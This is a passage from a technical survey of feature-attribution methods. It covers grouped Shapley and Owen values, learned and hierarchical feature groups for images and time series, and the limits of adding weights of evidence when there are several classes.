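Scores for individual features can't capture even the simplest interaction without error. If the model is x₁x₂, both features equal 1, and their scores are a and b, then inserting feature 1 alone leaves the output at 0, so the error is |a|. Inserting feature 2 alone gives an error of |b|, and inserting both gives |1 − a − b|. These three errors add up to at least 1 for any a and b. The Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 reach this minimum, but so do scores of 0 and 0. A single score of 1 for the pair, counted only when both features are present, has no error.

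You and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total error for larger models of this kind. They divide the features into three equal blocks, and the model's output is the product of all features in the first two blocks plus the product of all features in the last two. The minimum total error they calculated grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. They call the features "correlated", but the proof is about features that are multiplied together in the model, which this literature usually calls interaction. The bound applies to every method that gives each feature one number and adds the numbers up, so no improved version of the Shapley value can avoid it.

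Two groups, one with the first two blocks and one with the last two, are enough to bring the error to zero. According to DebugML, the project's blog, a group adds its score only if all of its features are present. The two groups share the middle block, so they don't form a partition. No partition could achieve zero error here, because only the interaction terms m(T), used as group scores, reproduce the output for every set of features, and these terms belong to two overlapping sets.

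Nobody knows the right groups for a photograph, so Sum-of-Parts learns them. One trained component proposes up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the image patches or words. An existing model with fixed parameters predicts from each group separately, with everything else blanked out. Another trained component weights the groups, and the final prediction is the weighted sum of the separate predictions. The explanation adds up exactly to the new model's output because the model computes its output as this sum.

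Sum-of-Parts is less accurate than the original model. It made errors in 26.7% of cases on a set of ImageNet photographs, compared with 9.7% for the original, and in 36.6% compared with 31.8% on a reading-comprehension task. You et al. also tested 14 other methods that predict from selected features, and none had a lower error than Sum-of-Parts on any of the three tasks. But Sum-of-Parts explains only its own predictions, so someone who needs to explain the decisions of a model already in use would have to replace it with a less accurate one.

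Conclusions drawn from learned groups can also change. The team used Sum-of-Parts to study which structures in maps of cosmic matter help predict two properties of the early universe, the overall density of matter and how unevenly it is spread. DebugML reported that dense clusters had higher weights for predicting unevenness, but in the 2025 paper they had a higher average weight for predicting overall density (34.0%, against 28.5% for unevenness). Voids, the emptier regions, had higher weights for overall density in both accounts. It is unclear whether different learned groups caused the reversal for clusters, but anyone using such groups for science would want to train the system several times and compare the results.

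### Comparing groupings on the same classifiers

A recent comparison on image classifiers suggests that the grouping matters more for some models than for others. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) look for pixels that interact and gradually merge them into sets, favouring pixels from the same region of the image to keep the sets coherent. They tried regions from the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects, regions from Quickshift, an older method that groups nearby pixels of similar colour, and no regions at all.

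They then replaced the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. A higher number in the table means a larger drop, and so a better choice of important pixels. ImageNet contains photographs of many kinds of objects, and CUB contains photographs of birds.

| Images | Classifier | Segment Anything | Quickshift | No regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
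| ImageNet | ResNet | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| CUB | VGG | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| CUB | ResNet | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| CUB | DenseNet | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CUB | MobileNet | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

For three of the four classifiers on ImageNet, the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Object outlines helped ResNet on ImageNet and three of the classifiers on birds, but not MobileNet. Where the search started often mattered more. When Mehrotra and colleagues kept the Segment Anything regions but started from random pixels instead of the most important ones, VGG's score on birds fell from 0.65 to 0.50.

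Two groupings can score equally in this table while highlighting different parts of the same bird, because the test measures only how much accuracy depends on the top-ranked pixels.

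## What does the Owen value do differently?

The Owen value gives every feature its own score, and the scores of a group's members sum to the grouped Shapley value of that group. This removes the gap between summed and grouped scores, but only for the partition used in the calculation. The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed the value in 1977 for players who have already formed alliances, such as political parties or cartels.

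### Dividing the output twice

*The Shapley-Solidarity Value for Games with a Coalition Structure* (Calvo and Gutiérrez, 2013) describes Owen's construction as a two-stage process. First, the groups play a game among themselves, called the quotient game, and each group's share is its grouped Shapley value. The members of each group then divide that share in a second game inside the group.

The second game needs a worth for every set of the group's members. To find the worth of a set S, Owen removes the group's other members, lets S take the group's place in the quotient game, and uses the Shapley value S would receive there. A member who could do well with the other groups, even without its partners, therefore receives more of the group's share.

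Alonso-Meijide, Carreras and colleagues (2014), in *The proportional partitional Shapley value*, give an example with gloves. One person owns two right gloves, two others own one left glove each, and every pair is worth $1. If the owner of the right gloves forms a group with one left-glove owner, the group can earn $1 alone. It splits the second dollar equally with the other left-glove owner, so its share is $1.50.

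The Owen value divides the $1.50 based on what each member could get without the other. The owner of the right gloves could still make one pair with the outsider and receive $0.50. The left-glove owner would get nothing, because two left gloves don't make a pair. Averaging over the two orders in which they could join the group gives the owner of the right gloves (0.50 + 1.50)/2 = $1 and the left-glove owner (0 + 1)/2 = $0.50.

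The Aumann–Drèze value, proposed in 1974, instead divides among each group's members only what that group can produce alone. Here the partners would receive $0.50 each and the outsider nothing. These scores sum to $1 instead of $2, so this value is unsuitable for dividing a model's whole output.

### The formula and a shortcut

The two stages combine into one formula, which Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, state for any partition. Suppose there are g groups, and feature i belongs to group B, which has b members. Then

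Owᵢ = Σ over Q, Σ over S of [ q! (g − q − 1)! / g! ] × [ s! (b − s − 1)! / b! ] × [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ]

Here Q contains all the features of q other groups, and S contains s other members of B. Each of the other groups is therefore either completely known or completely unknown, while any part of B can be known. The first two brackets are the Shapley weights for the groups and for the members of B.

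The same formula also describes an average over the orders in which features could be added. The Shapley value averages over all of these orders, whereas the Owen value averages over only those in which the members of each group are added consecutively. For the game with m({3}) = 3 and m({1,2,3}) = 12, and with features 1 and 2 as a group, four of the six orders qualify.

| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
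|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The two missing orders are 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1. In both, a member of the group arrives last and adds the 12 points, so leaving out these orders lowers the group's total from 8 to 6.

With interaction terms, the calculation is shorter still. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya show that the Owen value splits each term m(T) equally among the groups that T touches, and then splits each group's part equally among the members of T in that group. The 12 points touch both groups, so each group gets 6, and features 1 and 2 get 3 each. Feature 3 gets the other 6 and keeps its own 3 points. Other partitions of the same game give different scores:

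| Groups | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| {1,2} and {3} | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| {1} and {2,3} | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| {1,3} and {2} | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Putting all three features in one group also gives 4, 4 and 7, because there are then no other groups to share with.

For 50 features in five groups of ten, the Owen formula for one feature has 2⁴ × 2⁹ = 8,192 terms. That is more than in the grouped Shapley formula but far fewer than in the ordinary Shapley formula.

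### Which axioms lead to the Owen value?

Owen showed that his value is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Three of them are Shapley's: efficiency, the null-player property and linearity, which game theorists often call additivity. The other two replace Shapley's symmetry:

- Symmetry within groups: two members of the same group receive equal scores if they add the same amount to every set.
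- Symmetry between groups: two groups receive equal totals if they add the same amount to every collection of other groups.

Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya prove that a single axiom, marginality, can replace additivity and the null-player property. Marginality requires a player's score to depend only on what that player adds to each set. They prefer it because additivity, though mathematically convenient, is not a fairness condition.

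Shapley's original symmetry, which gives interchangeable features equal scores, no longer holds under the Owen value. Features 1 and 2 are interchangeable in the example, but with groups {1} and {2,3} they score 6 and 3. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) explains that the partition restricts which sets can form, so the calculation compares interchangeable features in different circumstances when they belong to different groups.

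The null-player property keeps irrelevant features at zero even when their group receives credit. Calvo and Gutiérrez consider this too harsh for people, since a family would normally share with a child who earns nothing. In their alternative, a partner who contributes nothing can receive an eighth of the total. That may be reasonable in a family, but in a feature attribution it would give credit to an input that has no effect on the model's output.

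### What the Owen value settles

Under the Owen value, the scores of a group's members add up to the score the group would get as a single player. This is called the quotient-game property. In the example, features 1 and 2 get 3 points each when they are grouped, and the group gets 6 as a single player. Scoring by group and scoring by feature therefore give the same total for every group in that partition.

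They may still disagree about any other group. Adding the scores of features 2 and 3 from the same calculation gives 3 + 9 = 12, whereas the grouped Shapley value of {2,3} is 9. The ranking also depends on the partition. With {1,2} as the group, feature 3 scores three times as much as feature 1, but with {2,3} as the group, the two features score the same.

A player's score can change even when only other players regroup. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues consider six people with one glove each, two right and four left. Both right-glove owners and one left-glove owner form a fixed group. Each right-glove owner scores 0.75 if the other three left-glove owners stay separate, 0.69 if two of them unite and 0.58 if all three do. When two of the three unite, the third person's score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

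Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores across partitions, because a different partition creates a different game. An analyst who reports Owen values therefore has to report the partition too.

### Nested groups for images

An image has too many pixels for a single level of groups, so programs use groups within groups. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the SHAP library's partition explainer does this. The explainer cuts the image in half along its longer side, cuts each half in the same way, and continues towards single pixels.

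When every region T splits into two parts, T₁ and T₂, the Owen calculation takes a simple form. For a pixel i in T₁, with the set of pixels Q already visible,

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁)

The pixel's score is the average of two cases, one with the neighbouring part T₂ visible and one with it hidden. When the splitting stops, each pixel in a region gets an equal share of the region's effect on the output.

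Splitting every region quickly increases the number of model runs. Rashid and colleagues count 2 runs for one level of splitting, 10 for two levels and 42 for three. Five levels take 682 runs and still divide the image into only 32 regions. The partition explainer therefore sets a fixed limit on runs and splits the regions with the highest scores first.

A larger budget gives more detail, but it doesn't bring the scores closer to ordinary Shapley values. One tree gives exact answers to a different question, not rough estimates of those values. Three features can form three different trees of this kind, shown in the last three rows of the table of partitions above. None of them gives the Shapley values of 4, 4 and 7, but their average does. For any number of features, averaging over every way of placing them on a tree gives the Shapley values, because the averaging removes the asymmetry between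 groups and only the Shapley value has the remaining properties.

Rashid and colleagues object to the partition explainer's grid because its straight cuts ignore the objects in the picture. Their method, ShapBPT, builds a tree from the pixels upwards. It repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

(squared colour range) × (area) × √(perimeter)

Regions of uniform colour and compact shape therefore tend to stay together. The method then calculates Owen values from the top of the tree down, as the partition explainer does.

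The comparison of the two trees covered seven tasks, including classifying photographs, detecting objects and finding defects in hazelnuts. ShapBPT generally did better, both at identifying pixels that affect the output and at matching the outlines of objects. On the standard photograph task, though, the grid was slightly better at choosing which pixels to reveal first.

One of the seven tasks isolates the tree's effect on speed. It uses an artificial model that outputs the fraction of an object's pixels that are visible. This model has no interactions, so the exact Owen values are the same for every tree, and only the number of model runs needed to reach them can differ. ShapBPT needed far fewer runs than the grid. With a real neural network, the exact values can also depend on the tree, so the other six tasks can't show how much of ShapBPT's advantage comes from speed.

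Rashid and colleagues also varied the rule for building the tree, using 100 photographs and a budget of 100 model runs for each. They compared the highest-scoring pixels with the true outline of the object by dividing the overlap between the two areas by their combined area. The table shows how this measure changed relative to the full rule.

| Rule for merging regions | Average overlap across cut-offs | Overlap at the best cut-off |
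|---|---|---|
| Without perimeter | −2.65% | −3.78% |
| Without colour | −12.61% | −24.40% |

The choice of tree clearly matters, especially the use of colour. But these figures measure how well the scores match an object, not how much they change from one tree to another. Scores from two trees could match the outline equally well and still differ greatly at a particular pixel. With only 100 runs, part of the loss may also come from regions that the method had not yet split.

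In a small user study, 20 graduate students each ranked four types of explanation for four photographs. They ranked ShapBPT first in 51% of cases and the grid version first in 6%. The preference for ShapBPT was statistically significant against the grid version, but not against GradCAM or LIME at the usual 5% level (p = 0.079 and 0.092). Students said they liked ShapBPT's crisp, uncluttered pictures, which make an explanation easier to read but don't make it correct.

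### Building the groups from the model's own outputs

ShapBPT's tree depends only on the image, while *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) also uses the model to build its hierarchy. O-Shap uses edge detection to find small segments, runs the model on each segment separately, and merges neighbours that produce similar outputs. The goal is to keep the levels consistent, so if the model detects a dog in one segment, it should also detect a dog in the larger segment that contains it.

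Zhou and colleagues prove that their merging rule achieves this under the assumption that the model's output for a merged segment is the average of its outputs for the parts. That assumption may not hold for a model with interactions, and interactions are the reason the choice of groups matters.

On a set of ImageNet photographs, O-Shap matched the outlines of objects better than ordinary SHAP, with an average overlap of 0.338 against 0.278. It scored lower than SHAP on a test that used rectangular boxes around the objects, 0.471 against 0.615. With one common network, it took 2.52 seconds per image, compared with 3.65 for SHAP.

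These numbers don't isolate the effect of the groups, because the comparison leaves out the same Owen calculation with other segmentations. Zhou and colleagues compare O-Shap with a grid and with a standard method that clusters pixels by colour and position, but only with heatmaps for six images. O-Shap's heatmaps are more concentrated on the objects, but the heatmaps don't measure how much the scores changed.

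### Time series

For time series, the Owen value can stop a long history from counting as many separate features. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) predicts a week of hourly electricity demand in south-western Germany. Its model, SHAPformer, uses the previous week's demand and six other series, such as temperature, holidays and the hour of the day. The paper treats past demand as one player alongside the other six, then divides its score among the seven past days.

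This choice could have a large effect. If all seven days and all six other series shared a single positive interaction, ordinary Shapley values would give past demand 7/13 of the credit, or 54%, while the Owen value would give it 1/7, or 14%. Scoring the days still requires all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of days and other series, so the Owen value saves no computing here. The only reason to use it is a judgement about how to share the credit.

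SHAPformer is also fast because it learns during training to predict with randomly chosen inputs hidden, so it can later predict from any subset without sampling replacements for the missing values. On the German data, an explanation took 0.6 seconds, while a standard SHAP method that treated every hourly value as a separate feature took about 484 seconds. Grouping alone cut the standard method's time to 3.5 seconds. SHAPformer's forecasting error was only about 1% higher than that of a similar model without this training, but SHAPformer took much longer to train.

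In SHAPformer's explanations, past demand was the most important input. Ordinary SHAP values for the similar model, using the same 13 groups, put more weight on the hour and the day of the week. The models and their treatment of missing inputs also differed, so this comparison doesn't test the Owen value. Calculating both kinds of score for SHAPformer itself would be a direct test and would need no further model runs.

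### Signs of fraud

Naudot and colleagues use a fraud detector to compare the Owen value with simpler methods. Its inputs include the transaction amount, an unusual hour, a location mismatch, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN, which hides a user's location. The last three describe the login environment, so they form a group when the model is used to detect stolen accounts. On artificial data, the Owen value divided the credit differently from the ordinary Shapley value. Treating the group as one player gave a score for the login environment but no separate scores for its three signals.

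A simple calculation shows what information the Owen value can add and what it can hide. Suppose a detector raises its fraud score by 60 points when a large amount coincides with suspicious login signals, of which there are three. One version of the detector requires all three signals, and another requires at least one. The case to be explained has a large amount and all three signals.

| Method and model | Amount | Location | Address | VPN |
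|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, all three signals required | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Shapley, any one signal enough | 45 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Owen, either model | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The Owen value gives the amount and the login environment equal credit, which makes sense if they are two separate kinds of evidence and the model needs both. But it gives the same scores for two quite different models. Turning off the VPN would clear the customer's alarm under the first model but change nothing under the second. The ordinary Shapley values differ between the models, although readers would need to know how to interpret the difference.

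### Should unequal groups count equally?

Suppose ten features share one positive interaction, and nine of them form a group. The Owen value gives half the credit to the tenth feature and 1/18 to each of the others. The choice of partition can therefore make one feature look nine times as important as others that play the same part in the model.

This result comes from symmetry between groups. The other four axioms don't imply it, since a rule that weights groups by their number of members also satisfies those four. Zhou and colleagues leave symmetry between groups out of their list of axioms for O-Shap, so the equal weights in their formula don't follow from that list.

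Weighting groups by size can still leave players worse off when they unite, and it gives groups more for including members who contribute nothing. Calvo and Gutiérrez give an example with four identical players, in which one player alone is worth 2, two are worth 4, three are worth 5 and all four are worth 9. If two of them unite, each of the pair receives 2 under the Owen value and 2.083 with weights by size, both less than the 2.25 each receives when all are separate.

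Calvo and Gutiérrez argue that the game between groups should depend only on what the groups can produce, and that a group's size should matter only when its members divide their share. This is plausible for people, because members of a union agree to bargain as one. Grouping features involves no such agreement, so treating them as a unit needs a different justification.

One good reason to leave out orders that split a group is that some features become available together. A lender either has an applicant's credit file or doesn't, so an order that adds half the file, then the applicant's age, then the rest of the file describes something that never happens. But the same argument weakens the case for the second stage of the Owen value, which divides the group's score by considering cases where the lender has only part of the file.

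Other partitions depend on the question being asked. An engineer may want to compare past demand with the weather before asking which day mattered most, and a fraud investigator may treat the login environment as one line of evidence. Naudot and colleagues recommend merging features into a single player only when the group is a real unit of meaning or operation. This gives a reason to treat groups equally regardless of how many features they contain, since seven days of past demand are one source of information even when recorded as 168 hourly values.

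The defence is weaker for images, where the first split depends on a formula for colour or on the model's own outputs. Even in the fraud example, an unusual hour could reasonably belong to either group, because it might describe the transaction or be another sign that a stranger has logged in. If all five signals share an interaction worth 60 points, the hour scores 20 when it forms its own group and 7.5 when it joins the login group. That move also raises the amount's score from 20 to 30.

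## When do weights of evidence add up?

Shapley and Owen values start from a model's output and use a rule to share joint effects among features. The weight of evidence comes from probability theory, and the people who developed it wanted pieces of evidence to add up like weights on a pair of scales. The weights add up when there are only two possible outcomes and the pieces of evidence are independent given each outcome. If features overlap, or if there is a third outcome, adding the weights can lead to the wrong conclusion.

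### A scale for evidence

The weight of evidence that E provides for a hypothesis H is

W(H : E) = log [ P(E | H) / P(E | not-H) ] = log O(H | E) − log O(H)

Here O(H) is the odds of H, the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The two forms are equal by Bayes' theorem. If fever is twice as common among people with flu as among people without it, the likelihood ratio is 2, so learning that someone has a fever doubles the odds that they have flu, and the weight is log 2. A positive weight raises the odds of H, a negative weight lowers them, and a weight of zero leaves them unchanged.

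The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote about this measure in *The Probability of Induction* (1878). The statistician I. J. Good, in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (2003), credits him with coming very close to the modern definition. Good worked with Alan Turing, who used the measure to help break the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Turing's team expressed it in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One deciban is about the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive.

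In *Weight of Evidence* (1985), Good gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six is twice as likely with the loaded die, so it adds 3 decibans in favour of loading. Any other number is (2/3)/(5/6) = 0.8 times as likely, so it takes away 1 deciban. Ten throws with four sixes, in any order, therefore give about 12 − 6 = 6 decibans, which multiplies the odds of loading by about four.

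Changes in probability don't add up in this way. I. J. Good objects to using them as a measure of evidence because a rise from 50% to 75% would count the same as a rise from 75% to 100%, although the second makes the hypothesis certain. *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (Heckerman, 1986) shows that a measure must be the likelihood ratio or a monotonic transformation of it, such as its logarithm, if it meets three requirements. A prior belief and an update must together determine the new belief, successive updates must combine into one, and independent evidence must give the same update whatever came before it.

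MYCIN, an early expert system for medical diagnosis, used a measure that fails the last requirement. For favourable evidence, its "certainty factor" was the rise in a hypothesis's probability divided by the largest rise possible. In *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty*, a paper from the mid-1980s, Horvitz and Heckerman consider a hypothesis with a probability of 1% and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99. The evidence raises the probability to 50%, so its certainty factor is about 0.5. A second, independent piece of evidence with the same ratio would raise the probability from 50% to 99%, so its factor would be 0.98. But MYCIN stored only one factor for each rule, regardless of the evidence already seen.

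### Features that overlap or work together

Two pieces of evidence always satisfy a chain rule:

W(H : E₁ and E₂) = W(H : E₁) + W(H : E₂ | E₁)

The last term is the weight of E₂ for someone who already knows E₁. The sum is exact for any evidence, but that term can differ greatly from the weight of E₂ alone.

Suppose a patient's record lists "fever" and "high temperature", and every patient has both or neither. Each has a likelihood ratio of 2 for flu. The ratio for the two together is also 2, because the second adds nothing once the first is known. If the odds of flu start at 1 to 4, they rise to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Adding the two weights would instead multiply the odds by 4 and give a probability of 50%.

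Two findings can also carry more weight together than the sum of their separate weights. Suppose each of two blood markers is present in half of patients with a disease and half of patients without it. The markers are both present or both absent in 90% of patients with the disease, but in only 10% of the others. Finding one marker without testing for the other leaves the odds of disease unchanged, but finding both multiplies them by 0.45/0.05 = 9.

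| Evidence | First feature alone | Second feature alone | Second, once the first is known | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate symptoms | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Paired markers | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The table gives likelihood ratios, so the chain rule multiplies them. All the credit goes to the first feature if the two are duplicate symptoms, and to the second if they are paired markers. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half the credit, which is its Shapley value when v(S) is the weight of the evidence in S.

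If the order stays fixed, merging features that are next to each other doesn't change their combined weight. Merging features that are further apart can change it, because at least one of them has to move in the order. Suppose the order is cough, fever, high temperature, where cough is independent of the other two, fever scores log 2 and high temperature scores zero. If cough and high temperature are grouped at the start, the group gets the log 2 and fever scores zero.

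If the features are independent given H and also given not-H, a feature's weight of evidence doesn't depend on the order or grouping of the features. A naive Bayes classifier assumes this independence within each class. For such a classifier with two classes, *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) uses a formula in which a feature's Shapley value for the log odds is its weight of evidence minus its average weight of evidence in the training data. Under the same assumption, when features are merged, their weights of evidence add up, and so do their Shapley values.

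### Explaining a classifier step by step

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues turn the chain rule into a method for explaining classifiers with many features and many classes. The method puts the features into groups, such as related symptoms or patches of an image, and puts the groups in order. It then rules out classes in steps:

1. Choose a set of classes that includes the model's prediction, such as all viral diseases, and compare it with the remaining classes.
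2. Report the prior log odds of the chosen set against the rest.
3. Report the weight of evidence from each group of features, given the groups before it.
4. Discard the classes that were not chosen, and repeat until only the predicted class is left.

At each step, the prior log odds and the weights add up to the final log odds for that comparison. If the classes have no natural hierarchy, an algorithm chooses each set to maximise the weight of evidence in its favour, with a penalty for sets much larger or smaller than half of the remaining classes. A thousand classes then take about ten steps. Because this rule favours comparisons that the evidence strongly supports, the explanation can make the prediction look more clear-cut than other comparisons would.

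The order of the feature groups can also affect the result, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest using any known independence between groups to choose the order or, failing that, ordering the groups randomly or by weight. Because the method uses a single order instead of averaging over several, swapping two overlapping groups in that order can swap their scores.

In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) used an earlier version of the method to explain a breast cancer classifier that used 30 measurements of cells. They put the measurements into ten groups, one of which held the three measurements of a cell's radius. In one case, radius and area counted slightly against cancer, but the classifier still predicted it because concavity and compactness counted strongly in favour.

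The classifier was a naive Bayes model, so the weights added up exactly to its log odds. But a cell's radius largely determines its area, and naive Bayes double counts this evidence by treating the two features as independent. The explanation is faithful to the classifier, so it includes the double counting.

Most classifiers estimate the probability of a class given the features, whereas weights of evidence require the probability of the features given a class. For example, a logistic regression's output and the base rate are enough to calculate the total weight of evidence, but dividing that total among the features requires assumptions about how they depend on each other. For such models, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a second model to the classifier's predictions to estimate the missing probabilities. If that is too difficult, they treat the features as independent within each class.

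The scores can therefore depend on the second model as well as on the classifier. In a test where the correct weights were known, the estimates became more accurate as the second model received more data. But the classifier and the second model both assumed independent features, so the test couldn't reveal errors caused by that assumption.

### One test and three diseases

Comparing sets of classes raises a further problem, even if the features are independent within each class. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three equally likely diseases, A, B or C. A test comes back positive for 60% of patients with A, 90% of those with B and 10% of those with C.

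A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 6 for A against C, but only 0.67 for A against B. Among patients without A, half have B and half have C, so 50% of them test positive, compared with 60% of patients with A. The result therefore favours A over "not A" by a ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and raises the probability of A from 33.3% to 37.5%.

Suppose the patient takes the test again, and the two results are independent given each disease. A second positive result lowers the probability of A to 30.5%, below its value before either test, even though either result alone would have raised it.

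| Positive result | Ratio for A against not-A | A against B | A against C | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 37.5% |
| Second | 0.73 | 0.67 | 6 | 30.5% |
| Third | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 | 22.8% |

The ratios against B and C stay the same, but the ratio against "not A" falls because the mixture of diseases in "not A" changes. After one positive result, B makes up 90% of "not A". The chance of a second positive result without A is therefore 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, and the ratio drops to 0.6/0.82 = 0.73. The joint ratio for two results is 1.2 × 0.73 = 0.88, or 0.36/0.41 if calculated directly. Adding the two separate weights would give a ratio of 1.44.

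The ratio against "not A" also depends on how common B is relative to C before the test. If C is nine times as common as B, only 18% of patients without A test positive, and the ratio is 3.3. If B is nine times as common as C, the ratio is 0.73. A positive result favours A only when B makes up less than five eighths of "not A". If B is more common in winter, the same result could therefore count for A in summer and against it in winter, although the test works equally well all year.

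Alvarez-Melis and colleagues consider it an advantage that weights of evidence separate the base rates of the classes from the evidence. This is true when one class is compared with another, but when one side contains several classes, their base rates affect the weight.

The choice of sets matters too. After one positive result, B is the most likely disease, with a probability of 56%. An explanation could first compare {A, B} with C and then B with A, or first compare {B, C} with A and then B with C.

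| Steps | Ratio in the first step | Ratio in the second step | Final probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} against C, then B against A | 7.5 | 1.5 | 56% |
| {B, C} against A, then B against C | 0.83 | 9 | 56% |

Both explanations are correct, but in the first, at every step the test result favours the set that contains B, while in the second it initially counts against that set. The penalty for uneven sets is the same for both, so the automatic rule would select the first, which makes the evidence look more consistent.

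Multiplying the features' separate ratios can also give the wrong total for a set of classes, even if the classifier is an exact naive Bayes model, in which features are independent within each class. Two test results that are independent given B, and independent given C, are not independent given "B or C", because the first result helps to tell B from C.

### Why independent evidence stops adding up

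Researchers discussed this problem in the 1970s and 1980s because of PROSPECTOR, an expert system for finding minerals. Its method, which Duda, Hart and Nilsson described in 1976, multiplied the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. This is valid if the pieces are independent given the hypothesis and given its negation. Both assumptions can hold for any amount of evidence when there is a single hypothesis and its negation, but a difficulty arises when they must hold for each of three or more hypotheses, exactly one of which is true.

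Under these assumptions, evidence can still change the probability of a hypothesis. Pednault, Zucker and Muresan claimed in 1981 that it never could, but Glymour (1985) gave a counterexample in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*. It has three equally likely hypotheses and two pieces of evidence. The first piece of evidence has a probability of 1/2 under every hypothesis, like a coin toss, and the second occurs if and only if the first hypothesis is true. The assumptions hold for every hypothesis, yet the second piece of evidence raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 1/3 to 1. Glymour traced the mistake to an algebraic error in an earlier proof by another researcher.

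Glymour's example is unusual because the evidence completely rules out two hypotheses. He left open whether the claim would hold if evidence could not do that. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, showed that the claim still fails but that a weaker one is true: for each hypothesis, at most one piece of evidence can change its probability.

The proof is short. Take two pieces of evidence with overall probabilities a and b, and let c be the probability of both. Hypothesis i has prior probability pᵢ, and the two pieces have probabilities aᵢ and bᵢ if it is true. Independence given the hypothesis means that both occur with probability aᵢbᵢ if it is true. Independence given its negation then requires

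(a − pᵢaᵢ)(b − pᵢbᵢ) = (1 − pᵢ)(c − pᵢaᵢbᵢ)

Multiplying out and adding up these equations for all n hypotheses gives

(n − 2)ab = (n − 2)c

With three or more hypotheses, c must equal ab, so the two pieces of evidence are also independent overall. Putting this back into the equation for hypothesis i leaves

(a − aᵢ)(b − bᵢ) = 0

At least one of the two pieces must therefore have the same probability under hypothesis i as it has overall, so it can't change the probability of that hypothesis. With more than two pieces of evidence, the result applies to every pair. With only two hypotheses, n − 2 is zero and the sum gives no restriction, which is why the die example works.

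Different pieces of evidence can still affect different hypotheses. Johnson gives an example with four equally likely hypotheses:

| | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | H₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of E₁ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of E₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

E₁ changes the probabilities of only the first two hypotheses, and E₂ changes those of only the last two. This is a special case. In the three-disease example, each positive result changes the probability of A, so by Johnson's theorem the results can't be independent given "not A". Both are positive in 41% of patients without A, while independence would require 25%.

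Johnson concludes that independence given each hypothesis is often a reasonable approximation, but independence given its negation is much less plausible. His example is two instruments that measure the same quantity with independent errors. If we know the true value, one reading gives no information about the other. But if we know only that the true value is not 7, the readings are still likely to be close to each other, because both are close to the true value.

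The physicist Edwin Jaynes sets the same theorem as an exercise in *Nonextensibility beyond the binary case*, a section of his book *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. He uses the name "independent additivity" for the property that fails, which is that each piece of evidence adds the same amount whatever other evidence has been seen. He thinks people expect this property to hold because they confuse causal independence with logical independence. One test result may have no physical influence on another and still change what we should expect the other to be.

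Jaynes also points out that weights of evidence still add independently when two single hypotheses are compared. If the evidence favours one hypothesis over a standard alternative by 22.3 decibans and a second hypothesis over the same alternative by 31.9, it favours the second over the first by 9.6. Similarly, the test results always count against A relative to B and for A relative to C. Together, these comparisons determine how the odds between any two of the diseases change, but finding the probability of A still requires the prior probabilities of all three.

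Recent work on explanations still uses the assumption that Johnson criticised. When Lemaire and Clérot extend their method to several classes, they compare each class with all the others together and assume that the features are independent given that the class is one of the others. If this held for every class of a naive Bayes model, at most one feature could affect each class. In practice, the assumption is false and the scores don't add up to the model's log odds.

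For two positive results in the three-disease example, their formula gives A a probability of 42%, B 77% and C 1%, which add up to 120%. The correct probabilities are 31%, 69% and 1%. The formula raises A's probability from its starting value of 33%, when the two results should lower it.

Lemaire and Clérot mainly use the scores to find similar cases, which doesn't require exact scores. On 12 data sets, they classified each case by copying the class of the most similar training case. Their similarity measure averaged 83.1% accuracy, compared with 82.6% and 82.3% for two alternatives. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show a clear benefit, but it also doesn't suggest that the false assumption does much harm in this use.

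### Choosing which output of a network to explain

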